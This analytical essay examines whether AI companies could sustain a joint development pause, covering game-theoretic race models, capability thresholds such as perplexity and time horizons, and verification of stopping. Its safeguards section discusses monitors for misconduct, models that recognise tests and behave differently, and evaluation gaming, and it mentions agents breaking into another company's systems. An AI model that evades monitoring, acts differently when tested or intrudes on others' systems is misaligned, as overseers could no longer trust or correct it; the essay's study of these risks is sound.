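Keeping the pause is at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k. Rearranged, the condition is

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the table, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. This means d must be at least 0.50 if detection takes one period, 0.71 if it takes two, and 0.89 if it takes six. The longer a company can cheat unnoticed, the more it has to care about the future for the threat of a race to deter it.

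Ordinary financial impatience is not much of an obstacle to a pause. If a period is a month and a company discounts the future by 1% a month, the pause can survive a detection lag of up to 68 months. A pause is harder to sustain when a company expects the contest to end soon, because its rivals will then have little time to retaliate. If there is a 30% chance each month that the contest ends regardless of what anyone does, d cannot be above 0.70, and even a two-month lag is too long. Fear of rapid recursive self-improvement, which gives companies a reason to want a pause, therefore also makes the pause harder to keep.

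Even when this condition is met, a pause may not hold, because both companies racing for ever is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. With more than two companies, the threat to resume racing is also less targeted. If one of five defects and the other four respond by racing, those four lose the benefits of the pause too.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name five conditions that favour cooperation, and each has a counterpart in the example. High trust means a high p. Shared upside means a large R, and shared downside means a low P for both companies. Low advantage means T is not far above R, so a company gains little by cheating. Low exposure means S is not too bad, so a company that pauses alone loses little.

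Reducing T from 5 to 4 lowers the minimum d from 0.50 to 0.33 when detection takes one period. S does not appear in the condition for the repeated game, but it affects how much trust a company needs at the start. In the assurance game, raising S from 0 to 0.5 lowers the necessary p from one half to one third. Anything that reduces the loss from pausing alone, such as customers who stay loyal to a paused company, would therefore help a pause begin.

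### Penalties and false alarms

A fine can deter defection without relying on retaliation. Suppose an authority detects a defection with probability q and imposes a penalty F, measured in the same units as the payoffs. A company whose rival has paused expects T − qF from continuing and R from pausing. The penalty deters it when

qF ≥ T − R.

In the example, the expected penalty qF must be at least 2, so the penalty must be 4 if the authority catches half of all defections and 20 if it catches a tenth. An expected penalty of 2 also deters a company whose rival is still racing, because that company would gain only P − S, or 1, by racing too. Each company would therefore pause even if it did not trust the other, which a grim trigger cannot achieve.

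The size of the fine, F, limits deterrence because a company can lose only what it has. If the prize is large compared with the biggest fine a court can collect, better detection will not help, since the probability of detection, q, cannot exceed 1.

Monitors also make mistakes. Suppose they catch every real defection after one period, but wrongly report one with probability e in each period of an honest pause. The condition becomes d(1 − e) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). If e is 10%, the minimum d rises only from 0.50 to 0.56. The larger problem is that a false report will end the pause after ten periods on average, even though both companies have kept their word. Responding more mildly, by racing for a few periods and then pausing again, would limit the damage from a false alarm but also reduce the penalty for real cheating.

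With fines, the condition becomes (q − e)F ≥ T − R, where e is now the chance of fining an innocent company. If q is 50% and e is 10%, F must be at least 5 instead of 4. More sensitive monitoring usually raises both q and e, so it strengthens deterrence only if q rises by more than e.

### A defection that wins for good

The grim trigger assumes that a cheated company can bring the defector's payoff down from T to P. But suppose a defector reaches some capability first and keeps its lead permanently. It then gets T in every period, so defecting is worth T/(1 − d) and cooperating is worth R/(1 − d). Because T is greater than R, the company defects however patient it is. The earlier formula gives the same result if the defection is never detected, because d^k approaches zero as k grows. A fine also fails if the winner becomes too powerful to punish.

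*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a gloomier argument. If a catastrophe would hit both competitors equally, each faces the same harm whether it moves first or lets its rival do so. The risk therefore doesn't affect the choice, and each races as if the risk were not there, however large the catastrophe. This reasoning holds if the rival will build the dangerous system anyway, but not if one company's restraint would lead the other to stop, because restraint then reduces the chance of catastrophe.

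No frontier developer has yet gained a permanent lead, and Amodei estimates that their leads are short. But recursive self-improvement could make a short lead permanent. Threats of retaliation would then stop working at about the time companies most wanted a pause, which is a reason to set up a joint pause well before that point.

### Models of the AI race

Most formal models of AI development add detail to the simple game. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early example, models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid disaster if it wins. The team with the highest score wins, and choosing a higher safety level lowers a team's score. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and explains that a disaster leaves every team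 with nothing.

A disaster becomes more likely with more teams and more enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, *Racing to the precipice* finds that information about the teams' capabilities can also make a disaster more likely. A team that knows a rival is close behind is under pressure to cut its safety level, while a team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, has no such reason to do so. The entry *AI race* notes that developers who hear of this result may become more secretive, which would make it harder for them to trust one another.

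The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once and cannot respond to what they learn, so this result need not contradict the case for verification. In a repeated game, a company needs to know whether its rival has stopped so that it can reward restraint or respond to defection. Together, the two results suggest that verification should show whether companies have stopped while revealing as little as possible about who is ahead.

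Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study such a repeated race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. At each moment, two firms choose how fast to increase their capabilities, from 0 (a standstill) to 1 (full speed). Safety advances at a constant rate g, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level of safety. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β.

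In this model, the outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous racing is. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of what the rival does is not. Between these limits, either can happen. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. With an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace. But against a rival that always races, a leader gets slightly more by racing immediately (0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit rate) than by slowing down (0.3396), which is enough to keep the race going.

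Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its new models for a fixed lag, L, before releasing them. A firm that breaks the agreement gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. If g is one half and L is six months, the lead is three months of full-speed development. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing can hold only if L stays below a critical length. At high risk it can hold however long the lag is, and at low risk it cannot hold even with no lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. This supports Amodei's proposal for such evaluators, but the agreement depends on them only at intermediate risk.

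Their companion model in *Racing to Ruin* is less encouraging about transparency. In this model, stopping is permanent, and a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If detection is slow enough, both firms racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival may be the kind that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is high, endless racing between two rational firms becomes very unlikely. At intermediate levels, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm loses little by waiting for confirmation that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

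The number of competitors also affects how much firms invest in safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely if one of the firms succeeds. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. In some versions of the model, consolidation and commitment devices can each improve welfare. Gomez fears that a joint pause would concentrate power in a few companies, but the same concentration might make the race safer.

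#### How much a common rule achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares restraint by one company with restraint by all of them. The paper models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With three companies racing, this period lasts 18 months. A common rule on the share of computing power that goes to research would extend it to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. If only one company adopted that share, its rivals would slow down, but by less than under the common rule, and the risk would also fall by less.

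The model also shows why modest slowdowns achieve little. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the period only from 18 months to 22.1 months, because the companies' stock of computing power keeps growing. On this view, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits from September 2026, would not slow the race, since it sets no limit on speed.

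The size of these effects depends heavily on Gan's inputs. The 18-month period and the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed come from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgments, not measurements. Gan also chose the strength of competition so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition produces that share, so the model cannot be fitted. If the probability of catastrophe is 25% instead, competition for the prize accounts for 44% of the gap between racing and coordination, down from 65%. Both figures average over the order in which Gan removes the causes of racing. The advantage of a common rule over restraint by one company is more believable than the exact figures.

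Gan finds that if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace, which goes against a common worry about open models. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, leave some research out and reach foreign rivals. The result is therefore a poor argument for releasing today's models, but it shows how strongly the race depends on private leads.

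#### When regulating a race helps

A rule that slows everyone down is not always worth having. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) compares companies that follow safety procedures with companies that skip them and develop s times as fast. A company that always skips them has a probability p of suffering a setback, in which it loses all its gains. In the simulation, companies copy whichever strategy brings the largest gains.

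When the main prize is near, reckless companies win it s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p, so everyone does better by being safe if p is greater than 1 − 1/s. However, companies come to prefer safety on their own only when p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping procedures makes development one and a half times as fast, these limits are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them a dilemma zone, where safety would be better for everyone but companies choose speed. Regulation helps in this zone. Above 0.78 it is unnecessary, and below 0.33 it holds back development that would leave the companies better off on average.

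The authors report that the results also hold when the competitors share the setback. But the model measures welfare as the average benefit to the competitors, which leaves out harm to people outside the race. If OpenAI's agents break into another company's systems, as they did in July, most of the harm falls on the victim. Counting such harm would make regulation worthwhile at lower levels of p. The model suggests only that companies may not need a joint pause if the danger is small, or if it is so large and obvious that each would stop anyway.

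### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

Experiments on climate cooperation test the models' usual assumption that players know where the danger begins. Suppose ten players know they must together contribute 100 units to prevent a disaster. Each unit costs its giver 1, and every player loses 20 if the group falls short. If the other nine have given 10 each, the last player does better to give 10 than to lose 20, so everyone giving 10 is an equilibrium. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* describes nature herself as enforcing the agreement in such cases.

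Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 units. Within that range, one more unit lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 0.2 to the giver, who pays 1, but 2 to the ten players together. Each player now does best to give nothing, although the group would gain from every unit. Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. If the loss is equally likely to be 10 or 30, its average is still 20, so a player who goes by averages makes the same choice as before.

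Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found this pattern in the laboratory. When groups knew the threshold, fear of crossing it made cooperation almost certain, even if they were unsure how bad the consequences would be. When they did not know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed. Players' statements also became less reliable. Their proposals, pledges and contributions were closely related when the threshold was known, but when it was uncertain they pledged less than they had proposed and contributed less than they had pledged.

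Theory predicts that cooperation fails abruptly once uncertainty about the threshold reaches a certain level. In the ten-player example, this happens when the possible thresholds span 20 units. In a later experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied the uncertainty and found that behaviour changed sharply around the predicted level. Barrett told Climate Central that countries will try to do less than necessary unless uncertainty about the threshold is close to zero, and that climate science can never make it that small.

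AI developers probably don't know where the danger threshold lies precisely enough for fear of crossing it to keep them cooperating. They disagree about which capabilities are dangerous, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a death toll but doesn't identify which models could cause it. Companies could still agree on a precise limit, perhaps using published perplexity figures, but a model slightly above it would not necessarily be more dangerous than one slightly below. Because exceeding the limit would not automatically cause a disaster, the agreement would need detection and penalties to replace the fear that kept the laboratory groups cooperating. The climate games also left out the rewards of getting ahead of competitors, so they may make AI cooperation look easier than it is.

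### People playing at racing

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) restored that prize in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 338 people online to play in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5. Players who chose Unsafe also earned more immediately, getting 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every round, for an average of nine rounds. The company that got furthest won 100 units, or half of that in a tie.

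A winner or tied player could lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. In an average race, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 27 each if the maximum risk was 60%, and about 7 if it was 90%. At both of these risk levels, the pair would do better by always choosing Safe. But a player could beat a rival who always chose Safe, and win the whole prize, by making one Unsafe choice in nine. At the 60% maximum, this carried a setback risk of only about 7%.

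Players chose Unsafe often in all three groups, and no more often when the maximum risk was 60% than when it was 90%. Their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either, so both hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance failed. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that a player who had just played Safe and was level with the rival had almost twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if the rival had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more, though this result depended on the version of the analysis. Being ahead reduced Unsafe play with a p-value of 0.048 in one version and 0.113 in another.

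The players' response to rivals fits the repeated game, in which each company answers defection with defection. The researchers found it only after their planned tests had failed, and they caution that it does not establish cause and effect. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, funded one of the researchers. The players could not sign an agreement, pay a fine or hire a monitor, so the experiment shows how a race might escalate but not whether a joint pause would stop it.

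Language models cost less than human players but appear to be a poor substitute for them. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), frontier models played the same game and a version with more than two companies. The models followed more extreme policies than people did.

Role-play can capture more of the detail of real negotiations. In Intelligence Rising, participants act as the leaders of AI companies and governments while the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on several years of these exercises. Most players came from the United States and Europe, and many were much more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese officials or companies. The organisers saw no clear sign that confident players were more accurate. Americans also found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties. As participants learned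 more about AI over the years, the games focused more on the difficult parts of racing and coordination.

These exercises can reveal steps missing from a plan, such as deciding who calls whom when a company breaks an agreement. They cannot show how often real companies would defect. The organisers observed the games without a controlled comparison, and people who choose to attend may already think coordination matters. If participants cannot portray Chinese leaders well, the games are least informative about the international part of a pause, about which governments also know little.

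Companies might cooperate more or less than the students and paid volunteers in these experiments. A volunteer risks a small payment, while a chief executive risks billions of dollars and answers to investors, directors and employees who can leave, which could make a company more tempted to defect. But a company has lawyers, a reputation and years of dealings with the same rivals, and its staff can expose cheating, all of which could make an agreement easier to keep. Experimenters also tell players the rules and payoffs, whereas companies do not know T or P and may disagree about whether a joint pause is worth more than winning.

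## Whether capability can be measured alike across companies

A shared capability threshold needs a measure that gives equally capable models the same score at every company. The measure must also reflect how dangerous a model is, or a company could comply while building the kind of model the agreement was meant to prevent. The main candidates are the computing power used in training, tests of dangerous capabilities, the length of task a model can complete, and perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed in November 2026.

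### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Compute appeals to legislators because developers can calculate it before training starts and an operation means nearly the same thing at every company. California's frontier AI law applies above 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵.

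However, developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very uncertain about this estimate. A fixed compute limit therefore gets weaker over time. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, after two years the limit would allow a model that would once have needed four times as much.

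A developer could also obey a training limit and still get more from its model by letting it think for longer or running many more copies of it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. They show that the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose with the computing power used to train it and with the amount it used while answering. The paper compares more training to better intuition, and more computing power while answering to working through a problem methodically. Measuring computing power is still useful for deciding which models need closer examination, and records of its use may help prove that a company has stopped training.

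### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Tests of dangerous capabilities, which Alaga and Schuett would use to trigger a pause, come closest to measuring what people are worried about. But the result depends on the tools the model has, how many attempts it gets and how skilled the tester is at prompting it. Two companies could give the same model the same test and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold for a pause.

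Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, the ability company leaders worry about most, vary widely even within one company. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR reads her colleagues' November report as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released, and METR thought the true value could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and one person's productivity is not the same as the whole company's. If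 the threshold were a doubling of research speed, whether Anthropic had crossed it would depend on which of these figures it used.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement either. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also warned that the benchmark index favours tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate improvement.

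METR has begun to test research skills that are harder to check. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Someone who tested only coding would conclude that AI research was close to full automation, while someone who tested only judgment would conclude that it was far off. Both skills matter, but a model without good judgment can still speed up research a lot if people supply the judgment.

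A developer could pass such tests without making its model safer. It could test with few attempts and poor tools, or train the model to refuse questions like those in the test without removing the underlying knowledge. Honest testers also miss abilities they haven't thought of. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki says that he does not know what the next transformative capabilities will be and that "we may not be testing for them today".

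### Length of task completed

METR's time horizon puts very different tasks on a single scale based on how long they take people. METR has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records their times. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, about 4 minutes for GPT-4, about 3 hours for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

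METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If developers had agreed to stop at 24 hours, nobody could have said whether the model had passed the limit. The interval was this wide because METR can measure a model's horizon precisely only if its task set includes tasks the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* notes that Claude Mythos Preview then reached roughly 16 hours, the upper edge of METR's measurement range, where METR cautions that measurements are noisy.

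METR raised this ceiling on 20 November by adding much longer tasks, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If this is right, models would outgrow even a test set with room for tasks four times as long in about seven months. Timing people on tasks that take them weeks also becomes impractical, so testers have to rely more on estimates.

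A new set of tasks can change the results for old models. When METR (2026) replaced its set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. A 55% rise would move a model from 2 hours 20 minutes to about 3 hours 37 minutes, past a three-hour limit, even though the model had not changed.

The human times vary too. METR timed experienced contractors and let them use AI on some tasks, whereas *WeirdML Time Horizons* assumes a typical AI researcher working without AI. People with AI help finish sooner, so measuring a model against them gives it a shorter horizon. Two companies might therefore report the same horizon for models that differ in capability.

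Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and points out that its tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and rarely include penalties for mistakes. METR acknowledged the differences between its tasks and real ones. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that models handle much shorter tasks in practice, and that at an 80% success rate OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is a good reason not to assume that a model with a one-week horizon can do a week of unsupervised work at a company, but it is a weaker objection to using the horizon as a limit, since a limit only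 has to rank models consistently.

The bigger difficulty is that harm does not require long tasks. A model might take only a few seconds to supply the missing step in making a weapon, and many agents could divide a long attack into short pieces. Both could stay under a task-length limit. A developer could also give the model less time or fewer tools during the official test than its staff give it.

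### Perplexity

Pachocki's proposal of 22 November follows from his view that better prediction is what brings unforeseen abilities. The measure works as follows. Take a text of N tokens that the model did not see in training, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity).

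If a model assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three successive tokens, its log-perplexity would be 0.77 and its perplexity 2.15. On average, it would be about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, so a limit on development would be a score that models must not go below.

The table gives OpenAI's approximate log-perplexity figures and converts them to perplexity, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms. It probably did, because Pachocki treats the measure as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, which developers usually report in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, 0.76 would correspond to a perplexity of 1.69 instead of 2.14.

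| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity, if in nats | Ability Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities in the window of 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not propose that window as the limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until people can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Further limits would follow. He also wants shared norms for testing these models, and for attacking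 the arguments that they are safe, by the time anyone first uses the models.

Perplexity has advantages over the other measures. It reflects improvements in pretraining methods, which a compute limit misses, and it does not need new, harder questions every few months. Developers can also measure it before they turn a pretrained model into a product, and they can usually forecast it from smaller training runs. In comments collected by Mowshowitz, Cotra calls it a natural metric to create limits around.

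#### Comparing scores between companies

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses. The first is that laboratories are hard to compare when they use different training and test data. Even on the same text, scores can differ because companies use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict because each contains more of the text.

Suppose two models both have a loss of 0.80 nats per token, or 1.154 bits (0.80 / ln 2), but the first averages 4 bytes of text per token and the second averages 5. The first model's loss is then 0.289 bits per byte and the second's is 0.231, so the second is considerably better at predicting the text, although their published scores would be identical. If the second model predicted the text equally well with 4-byte tokens, its loss would be 0.64 nats per token. A developer barred from going below 0.70 nats per token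 could therefore comply by choosing longer tokens.

Measuring in bits per byte largely solves this problem. The unit may matter even for comparisons among OpenAI's own models, because the company changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published graph may not correct for the change. But the companies would still need to test their models on the same text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the text OpenAI used as a fixed snapshot of company code. Rivals are unlikely to get that code, and if they did, it could end up in their training data and make their models look better than they are.

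The choice of text also determines which abilities are measured. Pachocki concedes that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. A developer could therefore stay within a code-based limit by training a model heavily on biology and lightly on code. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) partly addresses this problem with a benchmark that measures perplexity across 546 kinds of text, because a single average hides differences between them. A similarly broad set of texts, held by an independent tester and scored in bits per byte, would be a much better basis for an agreement than OpenAI's codebase.

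The test set also has to be large enough. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. He also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but thinks possible. Suppose a model's loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 2 nats. The standard error of the average would be 0.02 with 10,000 independent tokens, which is as wide as the window from 0.68 to 0.70, and 0.002 with a million.

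#### What perplexity leaves out

Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding advocate of halting AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores. This is a serious problem for anyone choosing a limit, because past scores show only that abilities appeared as perplexity fell, not which score is dangerous.

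*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate. Suppose one model answers 8 of 10 yes-or-no questions correctly but puts 99% confidence in every answer. Its log-perplexity is 0.93, mostly because of the two confident mistakes. A model that gets only 7 right, with 60% confidence each time, scores 0.63. A developer could also make its pretrained model appear less capable by making it overconfident.

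Perplexity's most damaging omission, which Pachocki concedes, is progress made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. Over that period, the time horizon METR measures rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. A perplexity limit slightly below GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all of that progress.

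Pachocki's last weakness is that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Part of any text is unpredictable, so the score has a floor above zero, and near that floor a small improvement corresponds to a large gain in intelligence. A drop from 0.76 to 0.68 is the same size as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only about a sixth if the floor were 0.30. Negotiators would have to space successive limits without knowing how much capability each one allowed.

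Mowshowitz says Anthropic prefers tests of capability, and he criticizes it for not naming a concrete alternative to perplexity. He suggests that each company start by publishing scores that can be compared only among its own models. These scores would reveal sudden acceleration, but they would not provide a common stopping point, because two companies could improve by the same amount from very different levels.

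Combining two measures would make a threshold harder to get around. Developers could stop when a model reached either an agreed perplexity on a common text or an agreed result on tests run by a single outside body. The perplexity limit would catch a stronger pretrained model before anyone knew what it could do, and the tests would catch gains from later training. The outside body would have to test each model with the best tools and longest working times that the company's own staff use.

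### What would count as adequate safeguards

OpenAI would let developers pass a threshold once they have sufficient safeguards, so developers also need a way to measure safety. Pachocki suggests a milestone in monitorability, which is how reliably people can tell what a model is doing and why. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which developers now rely on heavily. In this kind of monitoring, a person or another model reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts and looks for signs of misconduct. Pachocki's proposal does not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed by International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

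Researchers can score a monitor by testing it on examples whose correct answers they already know. In October 2025, METR researchers studied whether monitors noticed when a model was also working on a hidden second task, and found that harder tasks were easier to detect. Both the share of misconduct the monitor catches and the share of innocent behaviour it leaves alone matter in such studies, and multiplying them gives a simple combined score. A monitor that catches 90% of misconduct and leaves alone 95% of innocent runs scores 0.86, while one that flags everything scores zero.

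A monitor that scores 0.86 might be inadequate in practice. If 100 runs in a million involve misconduct, this monitor will catch 90 of them and miss 10. It will also raise about 50,000 false alarms, which staff would have to sort through to find the 90. A shared standard would therefore need to set both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, list the kinds of misconduct the monitor must detect, and specify how quickly the company must be able to stop a run. It would also need separate security requirements, since even a perfectly monitorable model is dangerous if someone steals it.

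A good test score may not hold in real use, because models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. They can also become harder to monitor as developers train them further. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests, and today's main methods of auditing alignment to become less effective, as developers approach the next window. A developer should therefore have to show that people can monitor the model it wants to use, in conditions as close as possible to real use, and not rely on results from that model's predecessor.

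However, nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Whoever decides whether a developer may train past a limit would have to extrapolate from weaker models. This is safer if the limits are close together, so that developers can check monitorability after each small step and stop if it falls. Wherever the limits are, the developer that wants to continue should not choose the tests.

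## Whether outsiders can check that a company has stopped

Anthropic says it will extend its pretraining delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to WPXI. A rival deciding whether to hold back too would want independent evidence that no large training run is under way, either in Anthropic's known data centres or in an undeclared one. If a pause agreement also restricted what companies do with finished models, or let them continue once they had adequate safeguards, the rival would also have to check Anthropic's claims about its model use or safeguards, and the evidence for each kind of claim is in a different place.

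| Claim | Where the evidence is | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| No large training run is under way | Declared data centres | Measuring power and network traffic; re-running parts of training records; signed reports from chips |
| No undeclared data centre is in use | Anywhere | Chip inventories; satellite images; inspections; whistleblowers |
| A model is not being used for research | Company logs and staff | Embedded evaluators; private interviews; whistleblowers |
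| Safeguards work as stated | The company's internal systems | Attacks on the safeguards by outside testers |

### An early scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to check that nobody was breaking agreed rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Large runs need thousands of specialised chips, so the scheme concentrates on these and leaves consumer devices alone. It has three parts:

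1. Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. An inspector can retrieve the snapshot later.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights.
3. Governments monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody can build up a large stock of untracked chips.

A snapshot that matches no declared run is evidence of an undeclared one. Inspectors would not have to read every chip. If a share f of a company's chips took part in a secret run, and inspectors retrieve usable snapshots from n chips chosen at random, the probability that they find at least one from that run is

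1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a training run used 1% of a company's chips, checking 300 chips at random would give a 95% chance of finding the run, whether the company has 50,000 chips or 500,000. If the run used only one chip in 10,000, the same inspection would have about a 3% chance of finding it.

Shavit wanted inspectors to learn this without seeing the developer's confidential models, data or training settings. The paper breaks the problem into narrower technical challenges, and later researchers have made more progress on some than on others.

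Like most later proposals, the scheme checks how large a training run is, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defends this choice, arguing that rules against dangerous AI itself would be better but that people understand the dangers too poorly to write them. Size is a better guide for a pause in pretraining than for a permanent limit, because large runs are what the companies have promised to stop.

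### Finding every data centre

For a chip inventory, the manufacturer would report each chip's serial number and buyer. The buyer would report where it installed the chip, and inspectors would visit to confirm the location. Every later sale or move would need a new entry.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests adding security cameras, which could show whether anyone had removed or tampered with chips. It also suggests that inspectors could examine data centres for hidden rooms, following the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of checking the design of nuclear facilities.

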